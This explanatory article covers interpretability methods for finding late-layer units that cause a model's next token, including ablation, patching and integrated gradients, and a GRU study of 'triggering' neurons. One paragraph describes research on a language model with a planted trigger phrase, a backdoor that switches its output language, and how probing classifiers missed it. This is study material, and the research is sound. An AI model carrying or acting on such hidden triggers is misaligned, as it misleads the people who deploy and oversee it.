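# Identifying late-layer units that causally determine the next output token in language models

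## Units, next-token scores and causal tests

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model generates longer text one token at a time, running again after each new token is added to the input. It computes the probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary.

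Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, try to identify which small parts of a network determine next-token scores in the last steps before it outputs a token. A *unit* is any single internal quantity that a researcher can read and overwrite. It can be a neuron, one coordinate of a longer vector, or a *feature*, which is a direction in the network's activations that a second network (a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder) has learned to isolate. Units whose values correlate with a given output are fairly easy to find. But a unit that rises every time the model outputs "Paris" may be raising the score of "Paris", or it may be responding to the same cue as the units that do. Researchers can only tell which by changing the unit's value in an experiment.

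### How a transformer scores the next token

Most large language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a running sum. The model turns each input token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every token position, and the running sum at one position is called the *residual stream*.

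Each layer adds to the residual stream twice. The first addition comes from the attention block, which consists of several heads. Each head takes a weighted average of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds the result to the stream. Attention is the only operation that moves information between token positions.

The second addition comes from the MLP block (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers separately, and multiplies by an output matrix. The numbers just before the output matrix are the *neurons*. If $n_u$ is the value of neuron $u$ and $w_u$ is the row of the output matrix that belongs to it, the block adds

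$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w_u .$$

A neuron therefore always moves the residual stream along the same line, $w_u$, and its activation determines how far and in which direction. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta often used in this literature, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. In Llama models, the output of a second input projection also multiplies the activation, but the neuron is still the number just before the output matrix.

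One reason to treat these numbers as natural units, rather than arbitrary coordinates, is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the neurons into mixtures of one another would therefore change what the block computes. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this makes single neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own.

After the last layer the model normalises the residual stream. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The *unembedding matrix* then converts the normalised vector into logits. It has one column for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its column with the vector. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into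 probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}} .$$

Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. The difference between two logits is meaningful because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. A *logit difference* of 2 between "Rome" and "Paris" makes "Rome" about 7.4 times as likely as "Paris", regardless of the other tokens' logits. However, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit may raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

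Because everything up to the normalisation is a sum, one can write a logit as a sum too. With an RMSNorm at the end, neuron $u$ contributes

$$c_u(t) = n_u\,\frac{w_u \cdot (\gamma \odot U_t)}{\rho}$$

to the logit of token $t$, where $U_t$ is the token's unembedding column, $\gamma$ the gain of the final normalisation (multiplied in coordinate by coordinate) and $\rho$ its scale. The usual name for this quantity is direct logit attribution. It comes with a catch. The scale $\rho$ depends on the whole residual stream, so removing one neuron slightly rescales the contributions of all the others, and the sum is exact only for the run in which the researcher measured $\rho$.

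A neuron's large contribution toward the predicted token is also weaker evidence than it looks, because contributions of the opposite sign can cancel it. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) added up the contributions in eighteen models and found that those against the predicted token typically totaled about seven times the net.

### Late in depth and late in time

Before transformers, the standard network for text was the recurrent network, and some of the most direct evidence on the causes of a token comes from one. A recurrent network carries a single vector, the *hidden state*, from one time step to the next. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) gives the plain definition:

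$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t).$$

The function $f$ combines the previous state with the current input token $x_t$, and $g$ converts the new state $h_t$ into a probability for each token, using a matrix multiplication and a softmax. Both functions stay the same at every step. Information from tokens up to $x_t$ can affect later predictions only through $h_t$. In recurrent networks, a "neuron" is one coordinate of this hidden state. Researchers often prefer the gated recurrent unit (GRU) to the more common LSTM because a GRU has only one state vector to intervene on, while an LSTM has two.

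A unit can be late in depth, meaning that it sits in one of the last layers of the stack, or late in time, meaning that it acts at or just before the step at which the model outputs the token. In a transformer, these vary independently. For example, a last-layer neuron at the third token of a long prompt is late in depth but early in time. Most transformer experiments intervene at the last token position and compare layers. *Exposing the Functionalities of Neurons for Gated Recurrent Unit Based Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead compares time steps in a GRU. Its "triggering neurons", which change sharply one step before an assigned token appears, are late only in time.

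A last-layer neuron in a transformer affects the logits only through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. The activation of a GRU neuron one step before the output must first pass through a full application of $f$, which mixes it with every other coordinate of the state.

### Choosing candidate units

Researchers pick candidate units in several ways, and each leaves something different for the later experiment to test. The simplest way is to record every unit's activation on two inputs, or at two time steps, and keep the units that change most. A large change shows that a unit responds to something, but not that anything downstream depends on it, since its output weights may be tiny.

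One can also analyze a neuron's output weights without running the model. The dot product of its $w_u$ with each unembedding column gives a ranking of the tokens the neuron would promote if it fired. The ranking does not show when the neuron fires, or whether it ever fires strongly enough to matter.

Another method is to train a small classifier on the activations, for instance to predict which token the network will output, and keep the units the classifier relies on. Lee and colleagues select neurons this way but warn that the classifier is a separate system, so its success does not guarantee that the original network uses the same neurons.

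Classifiers can also fail in the opposite direction. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a model with a planted trigger phrase that switches its output from English to French. Their classifiers labelled the model's internal state as English through much of the middle and later layers, yet corrupting that state at any layer prevented the switch to French.

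Attribution methods estimate each unit's influence on a chosen score from gradients, which measure how fast the score changes when the unit's value changes slightly. They can rank hundreds of thousands of neurons in a few passes through the network, far fewer than testing each neuron separately would take. But they are approximations, and their results differ. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared a form of integrated gradients with a method that treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers, using six tasks and five models. Of the neurons that either method selected for a task, only about 16% were selected by both. At most one of two lists that different can be close to a complete account, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

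### Overwriting a unit

To test a candidate, a researcher runs the model, overwrites the unit's value partway through, lets everything after it recompute, and compares the output with that of the untouched run. *Ablation* is the removal of a unit by this means, and the replacement value defines the type:

- Zero ablation writes in 0.
- Mean ablation writes in the unit's average over some set of texts.
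- Resample ablation writes in the value that the unit takes on a different input.

The replacement value matters because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, zero has no special meaning for most activations. Setting a neuron that is normally around 0.8 to 0 may put the network in a state that never arises in ordinary use, and damage from such a state is weak evidence of the neuron's function.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that the performance losses from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models. Average activations in those models are very close to zero, so both methods substitute nearly the same value. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero.

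Replacing a unit's value with one from a counterfactual input, which calls for a different answer, can change the result much more than replacing it with an average. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both kinds of replacement on the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution for language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Accuracy fell by 19.6 percentage points with counterfactual values and by 6.2 points with averages, probably because a counterfactual value adds evidence for a wrong answer, while an average mostly removes evidence for the right one. An ablation result measures a unit's importance relative to the replacement value, so results that use different replacements are hard to compare.

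*Patching* is the more general operation of overwriting a unit, or a whole state, with its value from another chosen run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting, for example, one MLP output with its saved value, and measures the logits of "Rome" and "Paris". Both prompts are in English and concern the location of a landmark, so a shift toward "Paris" suggests that the patched activations carry the difference between the two landmarks. For the same reason, patching does not reveal the parts of the network that handle what the prompts share, including whatever part determines that the answer should be a place. In a recurrent network, the saved values can also come from another time step of the same run.

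Any of these tests needs a control, because removing enough units of any sort will damage a model. Li and Subramani draw a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types from outside the selection, and score necessity as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the selected set}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}} .$$

A model that scores 90% intact, 80% without the random set and 35% without the selected set would get 0.5.

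For finer measurements most researchers use the logit difference, often as a percentage of recovery. If the clean run has the behaviour and a corrupted run lacks it, patching a clean value into the corrupted run recovers

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\% .$$

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to accuracy, which stays the same until an effect is large enough to change the top token. But the logit difference can grow because the wrong answer's logit fell, which may happen when a patch breaks the model, so they advise looking at the individual logits too.

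### Necessary and sufficient

A unit is *necessary* for an output if removing it removes the output. It is *sufficient* if writing it into a run that lacks the output produces the output. Putting corrupted values into a clean run ("noising") tests necessity, and putting clean values into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests sufficiency. These are different properties, and *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the reason in a simplified network. The effect of patching depends on how much the unit's value differs between the two runs, the effect of ablation depends on how much the unit contributes in the present run, and neither quantity limits the other.

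Some authors use "sufficient" in a stricter sense, meaning that the chosen units preserve the output when all the others are ablated. Oskin applies this test to single predictions of a model he trained himself with the GPT-2 small architecture. Removing a set of thirteen components (neurons or single channels of attention heads) changed the predicted token, while removing thirteen at random did not. A set of eight could produce the token when every other component at that position was set to zero. Eight random components never did so in 115 predictions. The test removed components at only one position, so the eight could still use what the full network had computed at earlier tokens.

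A sufficiency result for a late-layer unit needs particular care because the unit's value already incorporates the results of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer that responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean value is enough to recover "Prize", so this test will never identify the attention head, even though the head is just as necessary to the normal computation.

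### Direct effects and effects through later units

A unit's *direct effect* on a logit runs through its own output weights, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, with all other units held at their original values. Its *total effect* also includes the effect of any changes it causes in later units. Ordinary ablation and patching measure the total effect, because everything downstream is recomputed. Researchers separate the two with path patching, which passes the altered value to one chosen recipient, such as the logits or a single later neuron, and the original value to all others.

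A unit's direct and total effects can differ in either direction. A neuron in an early layer may have almost no direct effect but a large total effect if later neurons respond to it. The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect, because later components may compensate when a unit is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on this "Hydra effect" in which the compensation was about 0.7 of the original contribution, so removing a component that adds 1 to a logit would lower the logit by only about 0.3. For neurons in the last layer, the two effects are nearly equal because no later layer can amplify or offset their output, which makes these neurons the easiest units in a transformer to test cleanly.

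### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a score with respect to a unit describes only very small changes around the unit's present value, so it misses the unit's effect when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $f$ rises from 0 to 1. But $f$ is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero even though the whole rise is due to $x$.

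Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up gradients along a path. One chooses a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of the signal, often a vector of zeros, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual values $x$. For a score $F$, coordinate $i$ receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

which is the average gradient along the line times the distance the coordinate has travelled. In the example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the attribution is 1, as it should be. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum; the original work suggests 20 to 300 steps.

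The attributions have a useful property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x') .$$

Together they account for the whole change in the score between baseline and actual values. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and holds for any smooth path between the two points, so it is not in itself a reason to choose the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it gives equal credit to variables that play identical roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They supply different sets of axioms that only this method satisfies.

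Integrated gradients began as a way to attribute a network's output to its inputs, and its extension to internal units is less settled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe several versions, some of which interpolate the model's input and others its internal values. They note that these versions need not satisfy the original axioms. Ferrando and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that even the standard form can be unreliable at predicting how a model behaves when its inputs change.

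### A worked example with two units

In one example, a score $m = \min(1,\, a + b)$ depends on two units $a$ and $b$. Both units equal 1 in the actual state and 0 at the baseline, and so does the score. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a tiny network with this behaviour to show where gradients and single removals both fail.

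| Measurement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the actual values | $a + b = 2$, where $m$ is flat | 0 for each unit |
| Integrated gradients, both units moving together | gradient 1 until $a = b = 0.5$, then 0 | 0.5 for each unit |
| Remove one unit | $\min(1,\, 0 + 1) = 1$ | no change |
| Remove both units | $\min(1,\, 0 + 0) = 0$ | score falls by 1 |
| Write one unit into the baseline | $\min(1,\, 1 + 0) = 1$ | score rises by 1 |

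The gradient of 0 is correct as a local statement: a small nudge to either unit leaves the score at its ceiling. As a measure of importance it would discard the only two units that produce the score. Integrated gradients divides the total change of 1 into equal shares. The 0.5 is a share of credit, and no experiment on this network would ever show a change of that size from removing or inserting a whole unit. (Some studies integrate over one neuron at a time and hold the others at their actual values, which here would give 0 again.)

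The removals show that neither unit is necessary by itself, but at least one of the two must be present. The insertion shows that each unit is sufficient alone. Inserting both raises the score by 1, the same as inserting either one, so their effects do not add.

If the score is instead $m = \max(0,\, a + b - 1)$, with the same actual and baseline values, it is again 1 in the actual state and 0 at the baseline. Integrated gradients again gives each unit 0.5, because the score stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises to 1 over the second. But removing either unit now reduces the score to 0, and writing either one into the baseline leaves it at 0. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, the first score is an OR gate, as with redundant backup components, and the second is an AND gate, as with components that depend on each other. An attribution of 0.5 per unit can't distinguish the two.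 A search that only removed units one at a time would miss both units in the OR gate, and a search that only inserted them one at a time would miss both in the AND gate.

This kind of redundancy occurs in real models. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They measured damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect, but removing all six produced a median divergence of 4.99. Removing six random neurons had an effect near zero.

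The researchers then kept the six and four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and set the remaining MLP neurons in the same six layers to zero. The median divergence was only 0.053. They had found the group using activation times gradient, a score that would be zero for both units in the OR example, so the six presumably don't overlap completely. The neurons act at the last token position, but they lie in layers 2 to 14 of 32, so they are not late-layer units.

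## Triggering neurons in a recurrent sequence model

Lee and colleagues trained a GRU to output an assigned token at an assigned step, then looked for the neurons that control the timing. "Late" here refers to time, not layer depth. When the researchers copied the triggering neurons' values from the step just before the token into an earlier step, the token usually came out early.

### Earlier counting units

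A network that must output a word at step six has to track how many steps have passed. Before 2023, researchers had found units that appear to do this, mostly in LSTMs. *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* (Liu, Levy and colleagues, 2018) describes 2016 work by Shi, Knight and Yuret in which counting neurons regulate the length of an LSTM model's translations. The activation of one such neuron falls with each source word the encoder reads and rises again with each word the decoder produces. Around the time it returns to zero, the probability of the end-of-sentence token jumps.

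Liu and colleagues found similar neurons with a simpler task. Their LSTM read a sequence of fixed length and had to output the middle token. In a model with 100 hidden units and inputs of 300 tokens, a linear regression on the whole cell state (the LSTM's long-term memory vector) predicted the number of tokens read so far with an $R^2$ of 0.998. The best single neuron reached 0.919. On a sample input, its activation rose in a straight line up to the middle token and then fell to nearly zero. This evidence is correlational, because they did not change the neuron's value to see whether the network would then store a different token.

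GRUs are worse than LSTMs at counting. An LSTM's cell state has no upper limit, so it can add a fixed amount at every step for as long as the input lasts, while the coordinates of a GRU's state always lie between −1 and 1. Liu and colleagues credit Weiss and colleagues (2018) with showing that LSTMs, unlike GRUs, can therefore count without limit. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) tried to use counting to explain why LSTMs generally do better than GRUs at translation and language modelling. According to Lee and colleagues, Weiss and colleagues also found that most GRU neurons change irregularly during a counting task. It was therefore unclear which GRU neurons, if any, do the counting.

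### The task and the model

The model is a sequence-to-sequence network. An encoder GRU compresses the input into one vector, and a decoder GRU starts from that vector and generates the output one token at a time. The model has no attention, so all information about the input has to pass through that vector.

The token-positioning task came from the same laboratory at National Taiwan University. In *Controlling Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Shen, Tai and colleagues (2019) built an acrostic generator, which generates text with a message hidden in a pattern the user chooses. In a master's thesis, Lee (2020) then found "storage" and "count-down" neurons in a GRU that had to reproduce sequences in order. The 2023 study studied a single assigned token instead and added the triggering and outputting groups of neurons.

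Lee and colleagues built their training data from pairs of consecutive lines in Project Gutenberg books and in song lyrics from the site Lyrics Freak. They picked a random token from the second line and appended it and its position to the first. In an invented example, the lines "the night is long" and "and i am far from home" could give the input "the night is long far 4", with the second line as the target output. No separator marks where the text ends and the instructions begin. The vocabulary has 20,000 tokens, and the training loss gives the assigned token no more weight than any other.

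The trained GRU put the assigned token at the right step in 98.5% of cases on Gutenberg and 98.1% on Lyrics Freak. Replacing the GRU with an LSTM gave an average of 97.5%, but the neuron analysis covers only the GRU. When several tokens were assigned at once, accuracy was 95.2%.

Time steps are numbered from the end of encoding. The encoder reads the assigned token at $t=-1$ and the position at $t=0$, and the decoder produces its first output at $t=1$. The assigned position is $T$, so the state at $t=T-1$ is the last one before the state that outputs the token.

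### How a GRU updates its state

At each step the decoder receives its previous state $h_{t-1}$ and an embedding $x_t$ of the token it has just output. It computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(b_r + U_r h_{t-1} + W_r x_t)\\
z_t &= \sigma(b_z + U_z h_{t-1} + W_z x_t)\\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh\big(b_h + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + W_h x_t\big)\\
h_t &= (1-z_t)\odot \tilde h_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1} .
\end{aligned}
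$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. In the last line, each neuron's new value is a weighted average of its old value and a candidate value $\tilde h_t$. The update gate $z_t$ sets the weights, so a neuron mostly keeps its old value when its gate is near 1 and mostly takes the candidate when it is near 0. The reset gate $r_t$ determines how much of each old value is used to compute the candidates.

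A neuron can therefore affect the next state either by contributing directly to the candidates or by opening and closing the gates that control what other neurons contribute.

The decoder's own words had almost no influence on the timing. When Lee and colleagues replaced every $x_t$ with a random token, positioning accuracy was still 98.0%, so the countdown runs on the hidden state alone. For their analysis of the gates, they drop both the input terms and the bias terms $b$. The random-token test supports dropping the inputs, but it is not evidence for dropping the biases.

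### Storing and counting neurons

The analysis covers the 50 most common tokens, which make up 48% of the data, and positions 1 to 13, which make up 75%. For each of storing, counting and triggering, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to find candidate neurons, filtered the candidates with integrated gradients, and overwrote the neurons that remained. They report the size of each group of neurons as a share of the hidden state.

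Storing neurons hold the identity of the assigned token. To find them, the researchers trained a classifier to separate the hidden states of runs that output a given token from those of other runs. The classifier was more than 95% accurate for all 50 tokens. Between 15% and 25% of neurons store any one token, and the same neurons store it whatever the position. Their values hardly change from $t=-1$ to $T-1$.

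Setting the storing neurons to zero at $T-1$ cut positioning accuracy to 10.7% on Lyrics Freak and 20.0% on Gutenberg. Overwriting storing neurons before $T-1$ with their own values from one step earlier left accuracy at 87.9% and 83.3%. So the values are fairly constant, although the remaining loss of 10 to 15 points means they do drift.

The zeroing result shows that the network depends on these neurons, but it is weaker evidence that they hold the token's identity. Zero is the middle of a GRU neuron's range, not an "off" position, so setting a fifth of the state to zero may disrupt the network in other ways. A more specific test would replace these neurons' values with those from a run with a different assigned token and check whether the network outputs that token.

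Counting neurons track the number of steps left. Here the classifier had to predict $T-t$, so the state at step 3 of a run with $T=5$ has the same label as the state at step 4 of a run with $T=6$. About 20% of neurons count for a given token. Their values drop when the encoder reads the position, and drop further for larger $T$. They then rise by a roughly constant amount per step and reach a high value at $T-1$. Some neurons do the reverse, jumping up and then falling.

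Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron rises by 0.15 per step and must reach 0.6 at $T-1$. It must start at −0.15 for $T=6$, which gives it five steps, and at −0.9 for $T=11$, which gives it ten. Much longer countdowns would not fit between −1 and 1 unless the steps were smaller, a limit Weiss and colleagues had described. The positions in this study were early enough that this limit did not matter much.

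To test the counting neurons, Lee and colleagues replaced their values at some step with those from $k$ steps earlier, leaving all other neurons unchanged. If these neurons determine when the model outputs the token, it should appear exactly $k$ steps late. This happened in 99.9%, 99.9% and 99.3% of cases on Lyrics Freak for $k=1$, 2 and 3, and in 99.5%, 99.3% and 98.9% on Gutenberg. These rates are higher than the intact model's overall accuracy, presumably because the test used only common tokens or runs that the model had got right.

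This is much better evidence than the correlations in LSTMs. General damage to the network could make the token disappear, but is unlikely to delay it by exactly the predicted number of steps.

### Outputting neurons

The last group acts at step $T$. The score of token $A$ is the dot product of the state $h_T$ with the token's output weights $W_A$, so neuron $i$ contributes $h_{T,i}\,W_{A,i}$. Lee and colleagues selected the neurons with the largest contributions. This is direct logit attribution, which is simpler here than in a transformer because there is no final normalisation. About 20% of neurons are selected for a given token, and their values tend to be close to −1 or +1.

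Zeroing the outputting neurons just before the output layer reduced positioning accuracy to almost 0%, while zeroing the other 80% of neurons left it at 99.9%. Zero has a clear meaning in this test because a neuron at zero adds nothing to any token's score. The outputting neurons are therefore necessary at step $T$, and they are sufficient even in the strict sense that they preserve the output when all the other neurons are zeroed.

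Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the neurons, because removing the largest positive terms from a sum must lower it. But the selection did not guarantee that the assigned token would still score higher than 19,999 others with only a fifth of the state left, since the same neurons also add to the scores of other tokens.

However, the outputting neurons do not explain why the model produces the token at $T$. They produce it because of their values at $T$, which something in the state at $T-1$ must have caused.

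### Selecting the triggering neurons

The search for that earlier cause went as follows, separately for each token:

1. Collect hidden states from runs in which the token is assigned. Label the states at $T-1$ as one class and the states from all earlier steps as the other.
2. Train a linear support vector machine to separate the classes. This classifier takes a weighted sum of the neurons and places its threshold so that the gap between the classes is as wide as possible. Continue only if its accuracy is above 95%.
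3. Apply recursive feature elimination: drop the neurons with the smallest weights, retrain on the rest, and repeat until a subset remains.
4. Compute an integrated-gradients score for each neuron in the subset and discard those with low scores.

Lee and colleagues recommend a lenient cut in the third step because later steps can remove false candidates but cannot recover missed ones. The procedure leaves 15% to 25% of neurons for each token.

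The 95% threshold is less demanding than it sounds. A run with $T=13$ has one state at $T-1$ and twelve earlier ones, counting from $t=0$. Unless the researchers balanced the classes, a classifier that always answered "earlier" would be right 92% of the time on such runs. In the example they describe in detail, accuracy is also measured on the training data. The classifier's success is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the method relies heavily on the later stages.

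### What the attribution measures

Integrated gradients divides a score among neurons, and the choice of score determines what the filter can do. Lee and colleagues use the model's probability of outputting the assigned token at step $T$, not the classifier's decision. For triggering neurons, the method runs the state at $T-1$ through one GRU update and the output layer, then divides the resulting probability among the neurons.

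The filter therefore discards any neuron that changes at $T-1$, and so helps the classifier, but has no influence on the token's probability.

However, the score measures influence on the token, not on its timing. Storing neurons also strongly influence whether the token appears at $T$, so the filter alone would keep them. Only the classifier selects for timing. Neurons that stay constant up to $T-1$ are of little use to it, so it should exclude most storing neurons.

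The procedure would not exclude counting neurons, though, because they reach their extreme values at $T-1$, which makes them good evidence that the step has come, and they clearly affect the output. It does not distinguish a neuron that has climbed gradually to its highest value from one that has suddenly jumped. Lee and colleagues accept that the groups can overlap, and they find that roles change over time, so a neuron may store the token before $T-1$ and then help to output it at $T$. "Triggering" therefore best describes a neuron's role for a particular token at a particular step.

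Two details of the attribution could also affect which neurons the method keeps. Their formula, read literally, moves one neuron at a time from its baseline to its actual value, which can miss redundant neurons, as in the OR example of the previous section. The formula also doesn't specify the baseline. If the baseline is zero, a neuron that jumps from −0.9 to 0.05 at $T-1$ gets a score near zero, even though its change would be one of the larger ones in the whole state, because integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline.

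### Making the token appear early

In the causal test, Lee and colleagues copied the triggering neurons' values at $T-1$ into the state at an earlier step $T-k$, with $k$ at least 2. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each triggering neuron and a 0 for every other neuron, the altered state is

$$h'_{T-k} = (I-D)\,h_{T-k} + D\,h_{T-1} .$$

The decoder then continues from the altered state. If the copied values are enough, it should output the assigned token at the very next step, $T-k+1$, which is $k-1$ steps early. The published results are for $T=6$, so the copied values come from step 5:

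| Step overwritten | Token should appear at step | Steps early | Lyrics Freak | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 99.8% | 94.2% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 96.4% | 93.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 84.1% | 90.4% |

(The original table numbers these columns from 1 to 4, which appears to mean steps back from $T-1$.)

Coincidental appearances of the assigned token at the earlier step cannot explain these rates. The 50 tokens together make up 48% of the data, so each fills slightly less than 1% of positions on average.

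It is less clear how special the chosen neurons are. Copying the entire state from $T-1$ would almost certainly work, because the next state depends only on the previous state and an input that has little effect. The experiment shows that copying only 15% to 25% of the state works nearly as well. The results table does not include the success rate for a random set of the same size, which is needed to tell how much of this is due to the selection. A random fifth of the neurons would presumably do much worse, since it would contain only about a fifth of the triggering neurons.

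Success falls with distance, especially on Lyrics Freak, plausibly because the neurons that the researchers did not copy differ more from their values at $T-1$ at earlier steps. At step 1, the counting neurons' values have only just begun to rise. If these neurons also affect the output directly, rather than only through the triggering neurons, they would make an early token less likely.

### How the trigger works

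Lee and colleagues hypothesize that the triggering neurons have this effect by lowering the update gate $z$ of the outputting neurons and raising the reset gate $r$ of the storing neurons. The outputting neurons must change a great deal between $T-1$ and $T$, or the token would already have appeared at $T-1$. Their update gate must therefore be near 0, so that they take their candidate values. Those values must also depend on which token is stored, so the reset gate of the storing neurons must be near 1.

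To check this, the researchers set all neurons except the triggering ones to zero at $T-1$ and computed the input to the outputting neurons' update gates. This input was negative, which puts the gates close to 0. They also masked only the triggering neurons for the token "i". This raised the average update gate of the outputting neurons from 0.067 to 0.410 and lowered the average reset gate of the storing neurons from 0.860 to 0.594.

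Because $\sigma$ flattens out near 0 and 1, these figures are easier to interpret after inverting it. An update gate of 0.067 corresponds to an input of about −2.6, and 0.410 to about −0.4. The triggering neurons, which make up at most a quarter of the state, therefore supply roughly 85% of the input to that gate. For the reset gate, the input falls from about 1.8 to 0.4, so their share is nearly 80%. These are estimates, since the published gate values are averages over neurons.

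For a single outputting neuron, suppose that its value at $T-1$ is −0.8 and its candidate is 0.95. With an update gate of 0.067, its new value is

$$0.067 \times (-0.8) + 0.933 \times 0.95 \approx 0.83 .$$

With a gate of 0.410, it is only about 0.23. In the real network, the candidate would also be weaker, because less information from the storing neurons would reach it.

The network must avoid outputting the token too soon, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the triggering neurons' values before $T-1$ also help prevent this. If so, the early-output test both removes the values that keep the gates in place and inserts the values that move them, and the success rate alone does not show how much each change contributes.

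### Sufficiency and necessity

The early-output test shows that the triggering neurons are sufficient in the weaker sense. Writing their values into a state makes the model output the token at the next step when it otherwise would not have, but only if the state's storing neurons already contain the token.

The test also doesn't show whether the copied values only signal that it is time to output the token or also carry information about which token to output. The values come from a later step of the same run, so the assigned token is the same in both states. One could settle the question by copying triggering values from a run assigned "night" into a run assigned "love". If "love" came out early, the signal would be purely about timing. Each token has its own set of triggering neurons, which suggests that the signal may not be entirely general.

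The evidence that the triggering neurons are necessary is indirect. Lee and colleagues report how often the model still outputs the token when they zero the storing neurons or the outputting neurons, but for the triggering neurons they report only the effect on the gates. With the update gate at 0.410, the outputting neurons would still move more than halfway to their candidate values. The token might fail to appear, appear a step late, or appear on time with a lower probability.

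A later study of a different network, *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025), did test necessity. It trained simple recurrent networks, which received random noise as input, to imitate processes that jump at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for three output symbols. In the 150-neuron networks analysed, activity stays in one region for a while and then moves quickly to another, which changes the most likely symbol. A small set of "kick neurons" starts these transitions, and silencing those neurons blocks the transitions. The kick neurons receive their input from larger populations of neurons that accumulate noise over time.

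These networks resemble counting and triggering neurons in that one population changes slowly and a smaller or more specific one converts the result into a quick switch. But their timing is random and nothing in them stores a word, so we cannot infer from this result whether the GRU needs its triggering neurons.

### Limits of the task and of single neurons

In token positioning, the user supplies both the token and the step, and the decoder outputs the token at that step even when its inputs are random. An ordinary language model instead predicts the next word largely from the words before it. The experiments therefore show how a network outputs a specified token at a specified step, but not how it selects a word from context or whether a GRU trained on plain text would develop triggering neurons.

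Individual neurons may also be the wrong units for a GRU. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* examined GRUs that memorise a sequence and then repeat it. A large GRU with 1,024 neurons marked positions by sharply shutting off individual neurons to further input, so different positions used different neurons. A smaller one gradually closed all of its neurons together. This smaller network stored each token as a vector with the same direction at every position, and the position determined only the vector's size. The decoder output the tokens in order from the largest vector to the smallest. Because no neuron in such a network belongs to any one position, a search for position-specific neurons would find nothing useful.

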